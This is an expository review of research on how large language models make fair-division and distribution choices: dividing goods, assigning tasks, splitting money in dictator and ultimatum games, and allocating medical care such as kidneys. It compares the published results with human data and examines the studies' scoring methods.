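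The models also differed in the divisions they generated. Llama most often produced one with the largest total (30.8% of its answers), while Gemini most often produced one that was envy-free but had no other notable property (19%).

### Larger divisions and the pull of the total

A handful of handmade cases can't show how models generally trade fairness against total welfare, so Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) generated tens of thousands of cases for *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the goods "fairly" and return only the assignments, with no reasoning.

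The main measure of fairness was envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), the weaker standard that allows envy only if removing a single item from the envied share would eliminate it. In symbols, for every two people i and j there must be an item g in j's share such that

vᵢ(i's share) ≥ vᵢ(j's share without g).

Divisions that fail this test can still earn partial credit. The score is the largest fraction c, up to 1, for which vᵢ(i's share) ≥ c × vᵢ(j's share without g) holds for everybody. If someone values their own share at 4, and would value the share they envy at 10 without its best item, the score can't exceed 0.4. Cookson and colleagues scored envy-freeness the same way but without removing an item, and measured efficiency as total welfare divided by the largest possible total, expressed as a percentage.

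For comparison, they computed the division with the largest Nash product, which is always EF1. The averages were:

| | EF1 | Envy-free | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 94% |
| Largest Nash product | 100% | 67% | 86% |

Compared with the Nash division, the models' divisions scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher on total welfare and 64 to 83 points lower on EF1. All three models lean towards total welfare, although Gemini's EF1 score is half that of the others. Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for corporate teams made little difference.

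Cookson and colleagues designed these cases to sharpen the conflict between fairness and total welfare. The goods have underlying market values, so people tend to want the same ones, and some people have more points to spread over the goods than others. In the standard case, with five people and 15 goods, each person has between 450 and 1,050 points. Someone with 1,050 points will value most goods more highly than someone with 450, so maximising total welfare means giving most of the goods to the person with more points. As the researchers widened the range, the models' EF1 scores fell quickly while total welfare stayed high. Multiplying all of one person's points by the same number can change which division maximises total welfare, but not which one maximises the Nash product. The models' choices may therefore reflect less an indifference to inequality than an assumption that a person with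 bigger numbers really gains more.

The models did much better on fairness in 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods where each person distributes 1,000 points among the goods. Equal points can't fully explain the improvement, because the models also did better on the Spliddit cases than on synthetic cases in which everyone had the same total. The small size of the Spliddit cases may be part of the reason. According to *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier draft by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, about 95% of them involve two or three people, and 63% involve six goods.

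The draft's synthetic cases also give a different impression of the same three models. They used independent random values from 0 to 10, which put fairness and total welfare in less conflict. On the larger cases, GPT-4o and Gemini fell well short of the largest possible total, yet GPT-4o's divisions were only about as fair as the ones that maximise the total, and Gemini's were less fair. Neither model was therefore trading one goal for the other. With only those cases as evidence, the models would have seemed bad at division rather than utilitarian.

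A model's apparent principle can also change when there is no longer exactly one item per person. With five people and five goods, the models tended to give everybody one item, even when this lowered total welfare. With ten goods, their EF1 scores dropped steeply and total welfare rose.

Some of the 6% to 8% that the models gave up may have been a mistake rather than a concession to fairness. Claude and Gemini came closer to the maximum total when the prompt grouped the values by item instead of by person. This layout puts everyone's value for an item on one line, which makes it easier to see who values it most.

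Prompts that named a goal give better evidence of a real lean. In one version, Cookson and colleagues defined EF1 mathematically and told the models to satisfy it as a fairness criterion. The divisions became fairer, but the EF1 scores still fell as people's totals diverged. When they posed the same requirement as an abstract puzzle, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed stable as the totals diverged. These two models could evidently meet the criterion, but did so less well when the prompt presented it as a matter of fairness. Cookson and colleagues suggest that when a prompt uses the word "fairness", models can mix the stated criterion with their own notions of fairness.

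Claude's scores fell even in the puzzle version. It may have kept trying to maximise the total, or it may have been unable to find a solution without writing out steps. Having people take turns picking their favourite remaining item is a simple method that always produces an EF1 division. The three models had all leaned the same way by default, but their results differed once the goal was named.

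### Judging one's own share

Apart from two of the ten questionnaire cases, which made the model one of the recipients, the model has so far been a planner with nothing to gain. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, instead put models in the participant role, on questions that 150 people had already answered. The model is one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one question, it values the whole treasure at 241 and its own share at 58, and it values the other three shares at 17, 73 and 93. Whether 58 is enough depends on the standard:

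| Standard | What the share must be worth | Does 58 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 93, the value of the best other share | No |
| Proportional | 60.25, a quarter of 241 | No |
| Maximin share | 57 | Yes |
| EF1 | 53, the value of the best other share without its best item | Yes |

A person's maximin share is the most they could guarantee themselves by sorting all the items into four piles and then taking the worst pile. The best way to sort these ten items leaves a worst pile worth 57. This standard sets a separate minimum for each person, based on that person's own valuations. It differs from the maximin rule, which ranks whole outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person.

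Some questions ask whether the share is acceptable. Others offer to swap it for another pirate's share, and Han and colleagues count keeping it as judging it fair. They gave seven models the same sequences of ten questions that the people had answered, and each model gave 1,500 answers.

The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person in 55% to 67% of cases. Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagree with one another. If three people accept a share and a fourth refuses it, a fixed answer can match at most 75% of them. Bigger models did no better. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, scored highest, and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion and reasons at length before answering, scored lowest. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, scored 61%. The models' answers matched people's most often for shares that were clearly tiny or huge, on which people also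 agree with one another.

The models were generally stricter than people. This table gives the percentage of shares that each judged fair:

| | Sees only own share | Sees all shares | Asked if acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 43 | 42 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 45 | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 77 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
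| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 19 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

The first two columns cover shares that are proportional, shares that only reach the maximin share, and shares that would be proportional with one more item. The three most advanced models, from three different companies, accepted 33%, 34% and 33% of these when they could see only their own share. If the three kinds were about equally common, a model would also accept about a third by taking every proportional share, meaning one worth at least a quarter of the total, and rejecting the rest. The three models may share this rule, but confirming that would require comparing their answers question by question.

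The models' written reasoning also supports this, although only three of the seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, provided reasoning that Han and colleagues could analyse. They used another language model to classify the reasoning by the fairness criterion behind it. When the three models saw only their own share, they relied on proportionality in 75% to 100% of cases. The advanced models accepted even fewer shares once they could see everyone's, partly because they then rejected proportional shares when another pirate had something better.

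People seem to apply two standards to a share, while the advanced models apply roughly one. People called a share acceptable 73% of the time but kept their share only 31% of the time when offered a swap. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures are 30% and 26%, as if a share were acceptable only when there is nothing better to swap it for. Most models answered the swap questions much as people did, so they are stricter mainly in what they call "acceptable". DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was more content with its share when offered a swap.

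The criterion the models used in their written reasoning also changed with the question. When they could swap, and their share wasn't already envy-free, they mostly considered only their own payoff. The same model can appear to follow different rules depending on what it has to decide, as with menus and generated divisions. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees had much less effect.

Some questions also told participants how much each of the other pirates valued their own share and the participant's. When a swap would have left neither side worse off, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Participants had their own shares at stake in these choices, and a model might judge the same division differently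 as a planner.

Han and colleagues also tried to make Phi-4's and Gemma 3's answers more like people's by fine-tuning the models on the human answers. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Phi-4's agreement with people rose on the acceptability questions, but mostly because it had learned to give the most common human answer, whether or not the share was fair. Since people called about 73% of shares acceptable, a model that always answers yes will match about 73% of their answers. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions dropped by more than 40%.

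The researchers attribute this result to the small amount of human data, which came mostly from the United States and Canada, and they don't claim that fine-tuning fails in general. But the result is a reason for caution when comparing models, because two models that had both learned to always answer yes would agree on every question without sharing any standard of fairness.

### Handing out work

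The Social Welfare Function benchmark tests how models distribute scarce work. Shi and colleagues told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to a 12-member team. Members earn a commission for every task they receive, whether or not they complete it. The members are smaller language models of very different ability, and the tasks are maths problems and factual questions. Each of the 63 runs has 50 tasks and takes about 100 rounds, because the mayor can reassign a task after a failure. Shi and colleagues instructed the mayor to make assignments both fair and efficient, and showed it updated figures for fairness and efficiency after every round.

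The benchmark combines the two goals in one number:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor distributed the tasks. It is the average gap between two members' task counts, divided by twice the average count. Equal counts give 0. If the mayor divides all the tasks evenly among k of the 12 members, 1 − Gini is k/12. The models' values of 1 − Gini ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, so their distributions were as unequal as dividing all the tasks evenly among five to eight members. Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them.

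The table compares six of the models with three simple policies that Shi and colleagues ran as baselines:

| | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random member | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
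| Member with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the members with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

All 20 models distributed tasks less equally than random assignment would, and all earned a higher return. To that extent they share a lean towards efficiency, though its strength varies widely, with returns ranging from 35 to 69 and scores from 18 to 30.

The score rests on a value judgement. It multiplies return by equality, so doubling the return makes up for halving equality, and no fact about the town shows that this is the right trade-off. Kimi K2 has the highest equality and Hunyuan-TurboS the highest return, but DeepSeek-V3 has the highest published score, which is presumably an average over the runs. Multiplying each model's average return by its average equality instead would put Claude Sonnet 4 first, at 33.8 against 32.0 for DeepSeek-V3.

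A high score doesn't indicate a balanced approach. A policy of always choosing the least-used member outscores every model, and so does the nearly opposite policy of concentrating tasks on the top earners. Random assignment outscores 15 of the 20 models.

In the July 2026 version of the study, Shi and colleagues still call the models' default orientation utilitarian. The word fits only loosely, because the models favoured output. If a member's welfare is the commission they earn, a task adds the same amount to total welfare whoever receives it, so a planner who maximises that total has no reason to favour the productive members. The models may also have interpreted the members as programs, because the prompt describes them by their scores on standard tests for language models. A model that did so could assign work very unequally and still favour equality among people.

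The models' returns were also far below the 122 achieved by picking from the top earners. Grok 4 did worse on both equality and returns than a policy of always choosing the member with the fewest tasks, so no weighting of the two could justify its assignments. Shi and colleagues found that low-scoring models tended to rely more on members' initial test scores than on their results. The number of tasks Grok 4 assigned each member had a correlation of 0.88 with the member's test score but only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Models with the same aim could therefore assign work very differently because they estimate members' productivity differently, which may explain some of the spread between models.

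When Shi and colleagues limited nine models to a single sentence of reasoning, eight distributed tasks less equally, but returns rose in only five and fell in the other four. These results only partly support their claim that models become more utilitarian when they "think less".

Direct pressure had a more consistent effect. Shi and colleagues added a threat of penalties for high inequality to the prompts of ten models. On average, 1 − Gini rose by 0.08 and returns fell by about 6. For Claude Sonnet 4, 1 − Gini rose by 0.23, slightly more than the difference between the most and least equal of the 20 models under the ordinary prompt.

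## Splitting money with another player

Economists have long studied fairness by having one person split a sum of money with a stranger, and many researchers have now given language models the same task. In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The model is a participant in both games, so its offer reflects some mixture of self-interest and fairness.

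Ultimatum offers also reflect what the first player expects the second to refuse. Suppose someone with $10 to split believes the other player will certainly accept $5 but will accept $2 only half the time. Offering $5 leaves them $5 for sure, while offering $2 leaves them $8 half the time, or $4 on average. Even a completely selfish player would therefore offer half. In the dictator game the other player can't refuse, so a generous offer is better evidence of how the first player thinks money should be distributed.

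A dictator's offer still can't identify a player's inequality aversion (α). Suppose the player counts their own welfare w times as heavily as the other player's, applies the α formula, and treats money as welfare. The best division then satisfies

amount kept / amount given = w^(1/α).

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of human experiments in which people gave away about 28% on average. Giving 28% is consistent with α = 0.5 and w = 1.6, α = 1 and w = 2.6, or α = 2 and w = 6.6. An even split implies w = 1 for every α above zero, and even a strict utilitarian would choose it if extra money benefits people less when they already have more.

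### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for players who have a stake in the outcome. It starts from what the player receives and subtracts one penalty for having less than the other player and another for having more:

value = own − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0)

The weight e measures envy and g measures guilt. (Papers usually call them α and β, but this α is not the one on the scale of aggregation rules.) With $10 to divide, an envy weight of 0.8 and a guilt weight of 0.6, four possible divisions compare as follows:

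| Keeps | Gives | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 4 |
| $8 | $2 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 4.4 |
| $5 | $5 | 0 | 5 |
| $4 | $6 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 2.4 |

This player gives half. Each dollar given away costs the player $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so giving is worthwhile when g is above 0.5. With a g of 0.4, keeping everything would be worth 6 and the player would give nothing. Unless g is exactly 0.5, an offer between nothing and half, such as 28%, is never the best choice under the formula, so researchers who fit it have to treat such offers as random variation. Dictator games also reveal little about envy, because giving away more than half is a bad choice for anyone with an e of zero or more.

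### Ten open-weight models as dictators

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten open-weight models on a dictator game. In their version the second player may reject the offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot, so a rejection costs the first player nothing. They used three descriptions of the game. The model either split the pot with the user, played as "Player A" against "Player B", or advised a Player A whose stated objective was to get as many points as possible. The table shows estimated offers as a percentage of the pot, for prompts that didn't ask for a reason:

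| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A | Splits with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

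Eight of the ten models offered close to half when they played as Player A. But OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral 7B recommended roughly half even to someone who only wanted points, when the right advice was to offer nothing. These three models seem to answer "about half" whatever the aim, so their even splits are poor evidence that they value equality. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models provide better evidence, because they offered about half as Player A but gave self-interested advice to someone who only wanted points. However, the two Mistral Small models offered much less when they split the pot with the user.

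Cook and colleagues also ran a version in which the second player chooses which of the two shares to take. This makes an even split both the fair offer and the selfish one. The models' offers clustered around half. This is a useful check on models that can also offer nothing, but a model that always answers "half" would pass it without understanding the rules.

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to every model except Gemma, whose offers never varied. They report the weights as logarithms. Converted back, the guilt weight is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and ranges from 1.5 (Phi 4) to 3.7 (OLMo 2) for the others. The envy weights range from 1.1 for OLMo 2 to 3.3 for Maverick. The human values they cite are about 0.42 and 0.49, and they conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

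The direction of that comparison is plausible, but the size of the weights means little. A player with a guilt weight above 1 would rather throw away a dollar of their own than be a dollar further ahead. The experiment didn't test whether the models would do that, because every dollar they gave up went to the other player. Any guilt weight above 0.5 makes an even split the best choice, so the difference between 1.5 and 3.7 reflects only how rarely each model's offers fell below half. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 could have very different guilt weights and still give the same answers nearly all the time.

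### Small changes in wording

Einwiller and colleagues tested how consistently models choose an even split when the wording changes. They gave a dictator game to eight models from eight companies, using ten neutral versions of the question and asking each version ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit, and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

Most models typically split the sum evenly. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Aversion to inequality can't explain these offers, because giving away the larger share is as unequal as keeping it. In the earlier formula, such offers require a w below 1, which means the model weights the other player more heavily than itself. Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, kept more for itself than the other models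 did.

Short system prompts made little difference, but the long ones that DeepSeek and xAI wrote for their own products made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini noticeably more generous. The long prompt written for Claude had no comparable effect. Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people usually become less generous. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an even split throughout. Einwiller and colleagues had each model convert its own written answers into numbers, so some of the erratic results may come from errors in that step.

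*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with human players in both games, using 100 answers from each model in each role. In the dictator game, GPT-4o gave away $50 out of $100 every time. DeepSeek and Qwen also gave more on average than people did, while Llama's offers did not differ reliably from people's.

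When asked for the smallest amount it would accept in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o always answered $1. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can describe both this answer and giving half, but only with very unequal weights. Giving half requires a weight of at least 0.5 on inequality in GPT-4o's own favour (guilt). Accepting $1 while the other player gets $99 requires a weight of at most 1/98, or about 0.01, on inequality against it (envy). A planner's rule that treats people equally can't produce this pattern, because it counts both kinds of inequality as equally bad.

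The results also depended on the answer format. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts, the results changed significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and task, with two other games among the tasks. The models were not choosing at random, however. When dividing payments with another player, the four models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999 on the consistency test that Chen and colleagues had given GPT-3.5-Turbo. But Wang and colleagues found that the models' preferences differed from one another in every game.

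### When the other player can refuse

The two games are most useful together, because the difference between a model's offers shows how it responds to the risk of refusal. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a working paper from the labour economics network IZA@LISER, ran both games with ten models. They based the instructions on a 2011 ultimatum experiment in villages in Northeast India. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and they told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. They asked each question 150 times. The table averages the offers over the five sums, as a percentage of the total:

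| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |

(The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the exact versions are uncertain.)

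The dictator offers range from nothing to almost half, which is hard to reconcile with a common standard. Five models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, which is sensible strategy. The other five offered less on average, and Polachek and colleagues infer that these models fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games. People's ultimatum offers in the Indian experiment averaged 19%, falling from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest they faced. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's ultimatum offers fell steadily as the sum grew.

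The instructions may account for some of the low offers. Polachek and colleagues followed the Indian experiment in telling the model that the smallest possible offer would let the first player leave with the most money. They also asked the model to respond as if it were human. DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1 may have taken the remark about money as advice, and GPT-4 may have given more weight to acting like a person. Repeating the request to respond as a human near the end of the ultimatum game instructions raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 21, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7.

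Some changes in a single model's offers don't fit any plausible rule. In the dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in all 300 answers for each sum, but exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Nine of the ten models also offered less in the ultimatum game when they already owned 493 rupees. A player who disliked inequality in total wealth would have offered more, unless they assumed the other player was just as rich.

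Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, studied the ultimatum game without any hint about the most profitable offer. Six models divided sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig also asked for the smallest share that the model would accept. The averages, as percentages of the total, were:

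| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Human players usually offer slightly more than 40%. Llama 3.3's average offer was similar, but its offers varied widely with its role. When splitting $10 with another AI, it offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. The other models' offers also changed with their role, but not all in the same direction. When the recipient was a human rather than an AI, four of the six models offered more and Gemma offered much less.

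The models often justified generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. But offering more than half helps avoid rejection only if the other player might turn down an even split, and the lowest offer each model would itself accept was below half on average. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that most of the models gave up a large part of what they could have earned. They call offers above half an "altruistic mode" and consider them a genuine feature of the models, not a mistake. The models' written reasons suggest something less coherent, because they describe the offers as prudent rather than kind, and smaller offers would have been more prudent.

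### The same payoffs in another setting

If a model splits a pot evenly because it cares about equality, it should still care when the same payoffs appear in a different setting. Cook and colleagues tested this by disguising the dictator game, a method they call "prompt masking". In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount but will sell at the full market price if the buyer declines. In another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent but is sure to find someone who will pay the full rent. In a third, a traveller sells leftover yen to a friend or acquaintance. In each version, the person deciding earns the most by giving nothing away.

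Offers mostly fell. OLMo 2 and Phi 4, which had offered about half of an openly described pot, suggested rent reductions of 22% and 16%. Both Llama 4 models dropped to zero in the two currency settings. But Phi 4 still suggested a discount of about 53% on the yen, and Gemma, which never gave anything in the original game, suggested a rent reduction of 13%. Cook and colleagues could also shift offers by altering the models' internal activity, but invented biographies had a large effect only on Gemma, explaining about two thirds of the variation in its offers and at most 6% in the other models'.

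Cook and colleagues think that masking works partly because it keeps the models from recalling the academic literature on these games. The models' reasoning supports this, but the disguises also change what would be fair. Two players facing an unowned pot have equal claims to it, whereas a trader owns the currency and owes a bank no discount. Someone who cares about equality could split the pot evenly and still charge the bank the full price. Separating the two explanations would require a disguise that keeps the equal claims but hides the experiment, such as two hikers dividing firewood they found together.

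### Do models repeat published experiments?

Language models are trained on textbooks and research papers that describe these games, so their answers may come from those texts. This worry goes back to some of the earliest work of this kind. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) first circulated *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* in 2023, using GPT-3, and have since revised it. They treat language models as simulated people, which they call *Homo silicus*, and run well-known economic experiments on them.

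The dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002 can separate motives that splitting a fixed pot can't. Suppose a player can choose either 400 for each person, or 400 for themselves and 750 for the other. The player gets 400 either way, so the choice shows whether they would rather raise the total or keep the payoffs equal. When Horton and colleagues told models playing these games to care only about equity, efficiency or themselves, the models chose accordingly. Without such instructions, some models chose the efficient option and others tended to be selfish. Neither group typically chose the equal split that is common with a fixed pot.

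Horton and colleagues accept that models may repeat memorised results, which could make a fragile finding look robust. They suggest changing the material to see whether the result survives, and did so with a different experiment, a survey about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods, places or events, then ten more meant to produce different answers. The main patterns held. They also cite a simulation whose results agreed with a recent study that contradicts decades of earlier work, which would be surprising if the models only repeated the older literature. Neither result shows where the models' dictator offers come from. Rewording can rule out only memory of a particular text, since a model may have learned the general lesson that people in such games share.

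The models recognise the games. In two examples of reasoning published by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identifies the ultimatum game, recalls that people often reject offers below 20%, and considers whether the user wants the textbook answer or the answer a person would give. It favours offering 5 of the 20 rupees in both examples. Yet its most common offer across the experiment was 1 rupee, so recalling the human results did not usually lead it to copy them.

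Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' written reasons that copying plays little or no role. Those reasons are weak evidence, because a model can reproduce a familiar answer without mentioning its source. The offers are stronger evidence, because averages ranging from 7.5% to 67.9% can't all be copies of the human average, and models that give half in the dictator game are not reproducing the 28% that people give.

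The models could, however, be reproducing the most common human offer in the ultimatum game, which is an even split. Some of the reasons that Cook and colleagues collected treat the dictator game as if it were the ultimatum game. Phi 4's reason for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of that size, and Gemma's was that it was betting on the user accepting a small amount over nothing. Neither reason makes sense in a game where a rejection leaves the first player with the whole pot. A model that treats the two games as the same and reproduces the usual human answer would offer about half, whatever it might choose in a case that wasn't in its training data.

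### A default answer, not a common rule

Equal splitting is best understood as a default answer that many models give when someone openly asks them to divide money that nobody has earned. For some models this default is strong. The same version of GPT-4o gave exactly half in Wang and colleagues' dictator game and between 43% and 48% in Polachek and colleagues', even though Polachek and colleagues told it that giving less would pay more. This behaviour would fit Chen and colleagues' suspicion that GPT drifts towards "50-50", but the model could also be confusing the dictator game with the ultimatum game.

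Not all models split evenly by default. Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1 gave little or nothing as dictators. Many of the models that do split evenly by default don't treat it as a rule, because their split can change with the size of the sum, the setting, or the repetition of a sentence. Even two models that always split evenly could disagree when equality reduces the total, such as when choosing between giving two other people $5 each and giving one $3 and the other $9.

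## Allocating care, valuing lives and ranking principles

In decisions about patients, the model is again the planner. These decisions also introduce facts that are absent when it divides a pot of money, such as age, past behaviour and nationality. Researchers seldom give anyone's welfare as a number in these cases, so the model has to estimate it.

### One principle, several allocations

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases about people with rare diseases. Each case ended in a choice between two options that served different principles of medical ethics. The four principles were autonomy (respecting the patient's own decision), beneficence (improving the patient's health), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing scarce resources fairly). The prompts did not name the principles, and the models answered with a single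 letter. When one option served justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, and every model chose justice at a higher rate than any other principle.

These rates show that the models lean towards justice, but not overwhelmingly. The published counts imply about 119 cases with a justice option, and each model answered each case once. With 119 answers, a rate of 50% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the lowest rate, Qwen 3 14B's 57%, could be chance. The ranking is also partly indirect, because no case that set justice against non-maleficence survived the quality checks.

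The models differed more in comparisons that didn't involve justice. They all preferred autonomy to beneficence, but they disagreed on whether to risk harming a patient to improve the patient's health. Qwen 3 14B chose the non-maleficence option in 31% of the cases that had one, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 58%.

Even where models agree on justice, they may not agree on whom to treat, because justice can mean several things. Suppose a hospital has $2 million left. It can spend all of it on Ann, who has a rare disease, and raise her welfare from 1 to 5. Or it can treat ten other patients for $200,000 each and raise each of them from 6 to 7. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four kinds of justice, which would apply as follows:

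| Kind of justice | What it looks at | Who gets treated |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Who is sickest or worst off | Ann |
| Equity | Who faces barriers such as distance or language | Ann, if she lives far from any specialist |
| Equality | Whether one therapy takes a disproportionate share of the budget | The ten |
| Overall benefit | Results for patients as a group | The ten, who gain 10 points against Ann's 4 |

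A planner treats the ten if its inequality aversion (α) is below about 0.96 and Ann if it is higher. Two models could therefore both choose "justice" every time and still differ in whom they treat.

Zhao and colleagues report that equality made up the largest share of the models' justice choices, and they conclude that models favour equal distribution over need. But under their definition, refusing Ann her treatment because it costs too much counts as equality, even though the refusal leaves her at 1 and everyone else at 7. A utilitarian would also refuse the treatment, so the finding may reflect concern about cost more than a dislike of inequality. The size of each share also depends on how many cases offered each kind of justice.

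The same caution applies to the similarity between models. Zhao and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly various factors were associated with the chosen principle. The association with the model used was only 0.067, so the models chose the four principles in similar proportions. They could still have disagreed about many individual cases.

The type of decision-maker in the story scored 0.504. Zhao and colleagues infer that models favour justice when a committee decides, and shift towards autonomy and beneficence when a patient or a medical team does. However, a committee made the decision in 91% of the cases that had a justice option, so committee cases would produce more justice choices even if the decision-maker had no effect on the models. Rewriting each case to change only the decision-maker would show whether it affects their choices. Cases from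 another source would also help, since GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, wrote all of these before people reviewed them.

### Which patient gets the kidney

Differences between models are easier to see when the cases describe particular patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, first released in 2025, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, which have since been replaced by newer models.

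When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of human respondents, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. But when the patients differed only in number of dependents, GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

Another experiment tested which patient features take priority. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. The 289 human respondents usually put age first but sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

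These priorities are opposite, but they conflict in only four of the 28 pairs, those where the younger patient drinks more. A DeepSeek model and Llama could therefore agree on up to 86% of the pairs.

Dickerson and colleagues compare this behaviour to a lexicographic ordering, in which one feature determines the choice and the others only break ties. The experiment can't distinguish such an ordering from a heavy weight on one feature. A model that gave age a weight of 3 and the other two features a weight of 1 would also choose the younger patient every time. Patients aged 30 and 31 would make a better test, because a model with a strict ordering would still choose the younger one.

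A preference for the young also fits more than one aggregation rule. A 30-year-old usually gains more years from a transplant than an older patient, so a planner who adds up years would choose the younger patient. So would a planner who gives priority to whoever has lived the fewest years. A case that separates the two rules would have the older patient gain more, for example ten years against the younger patient's five. Only the first planner would then choose the older patient.

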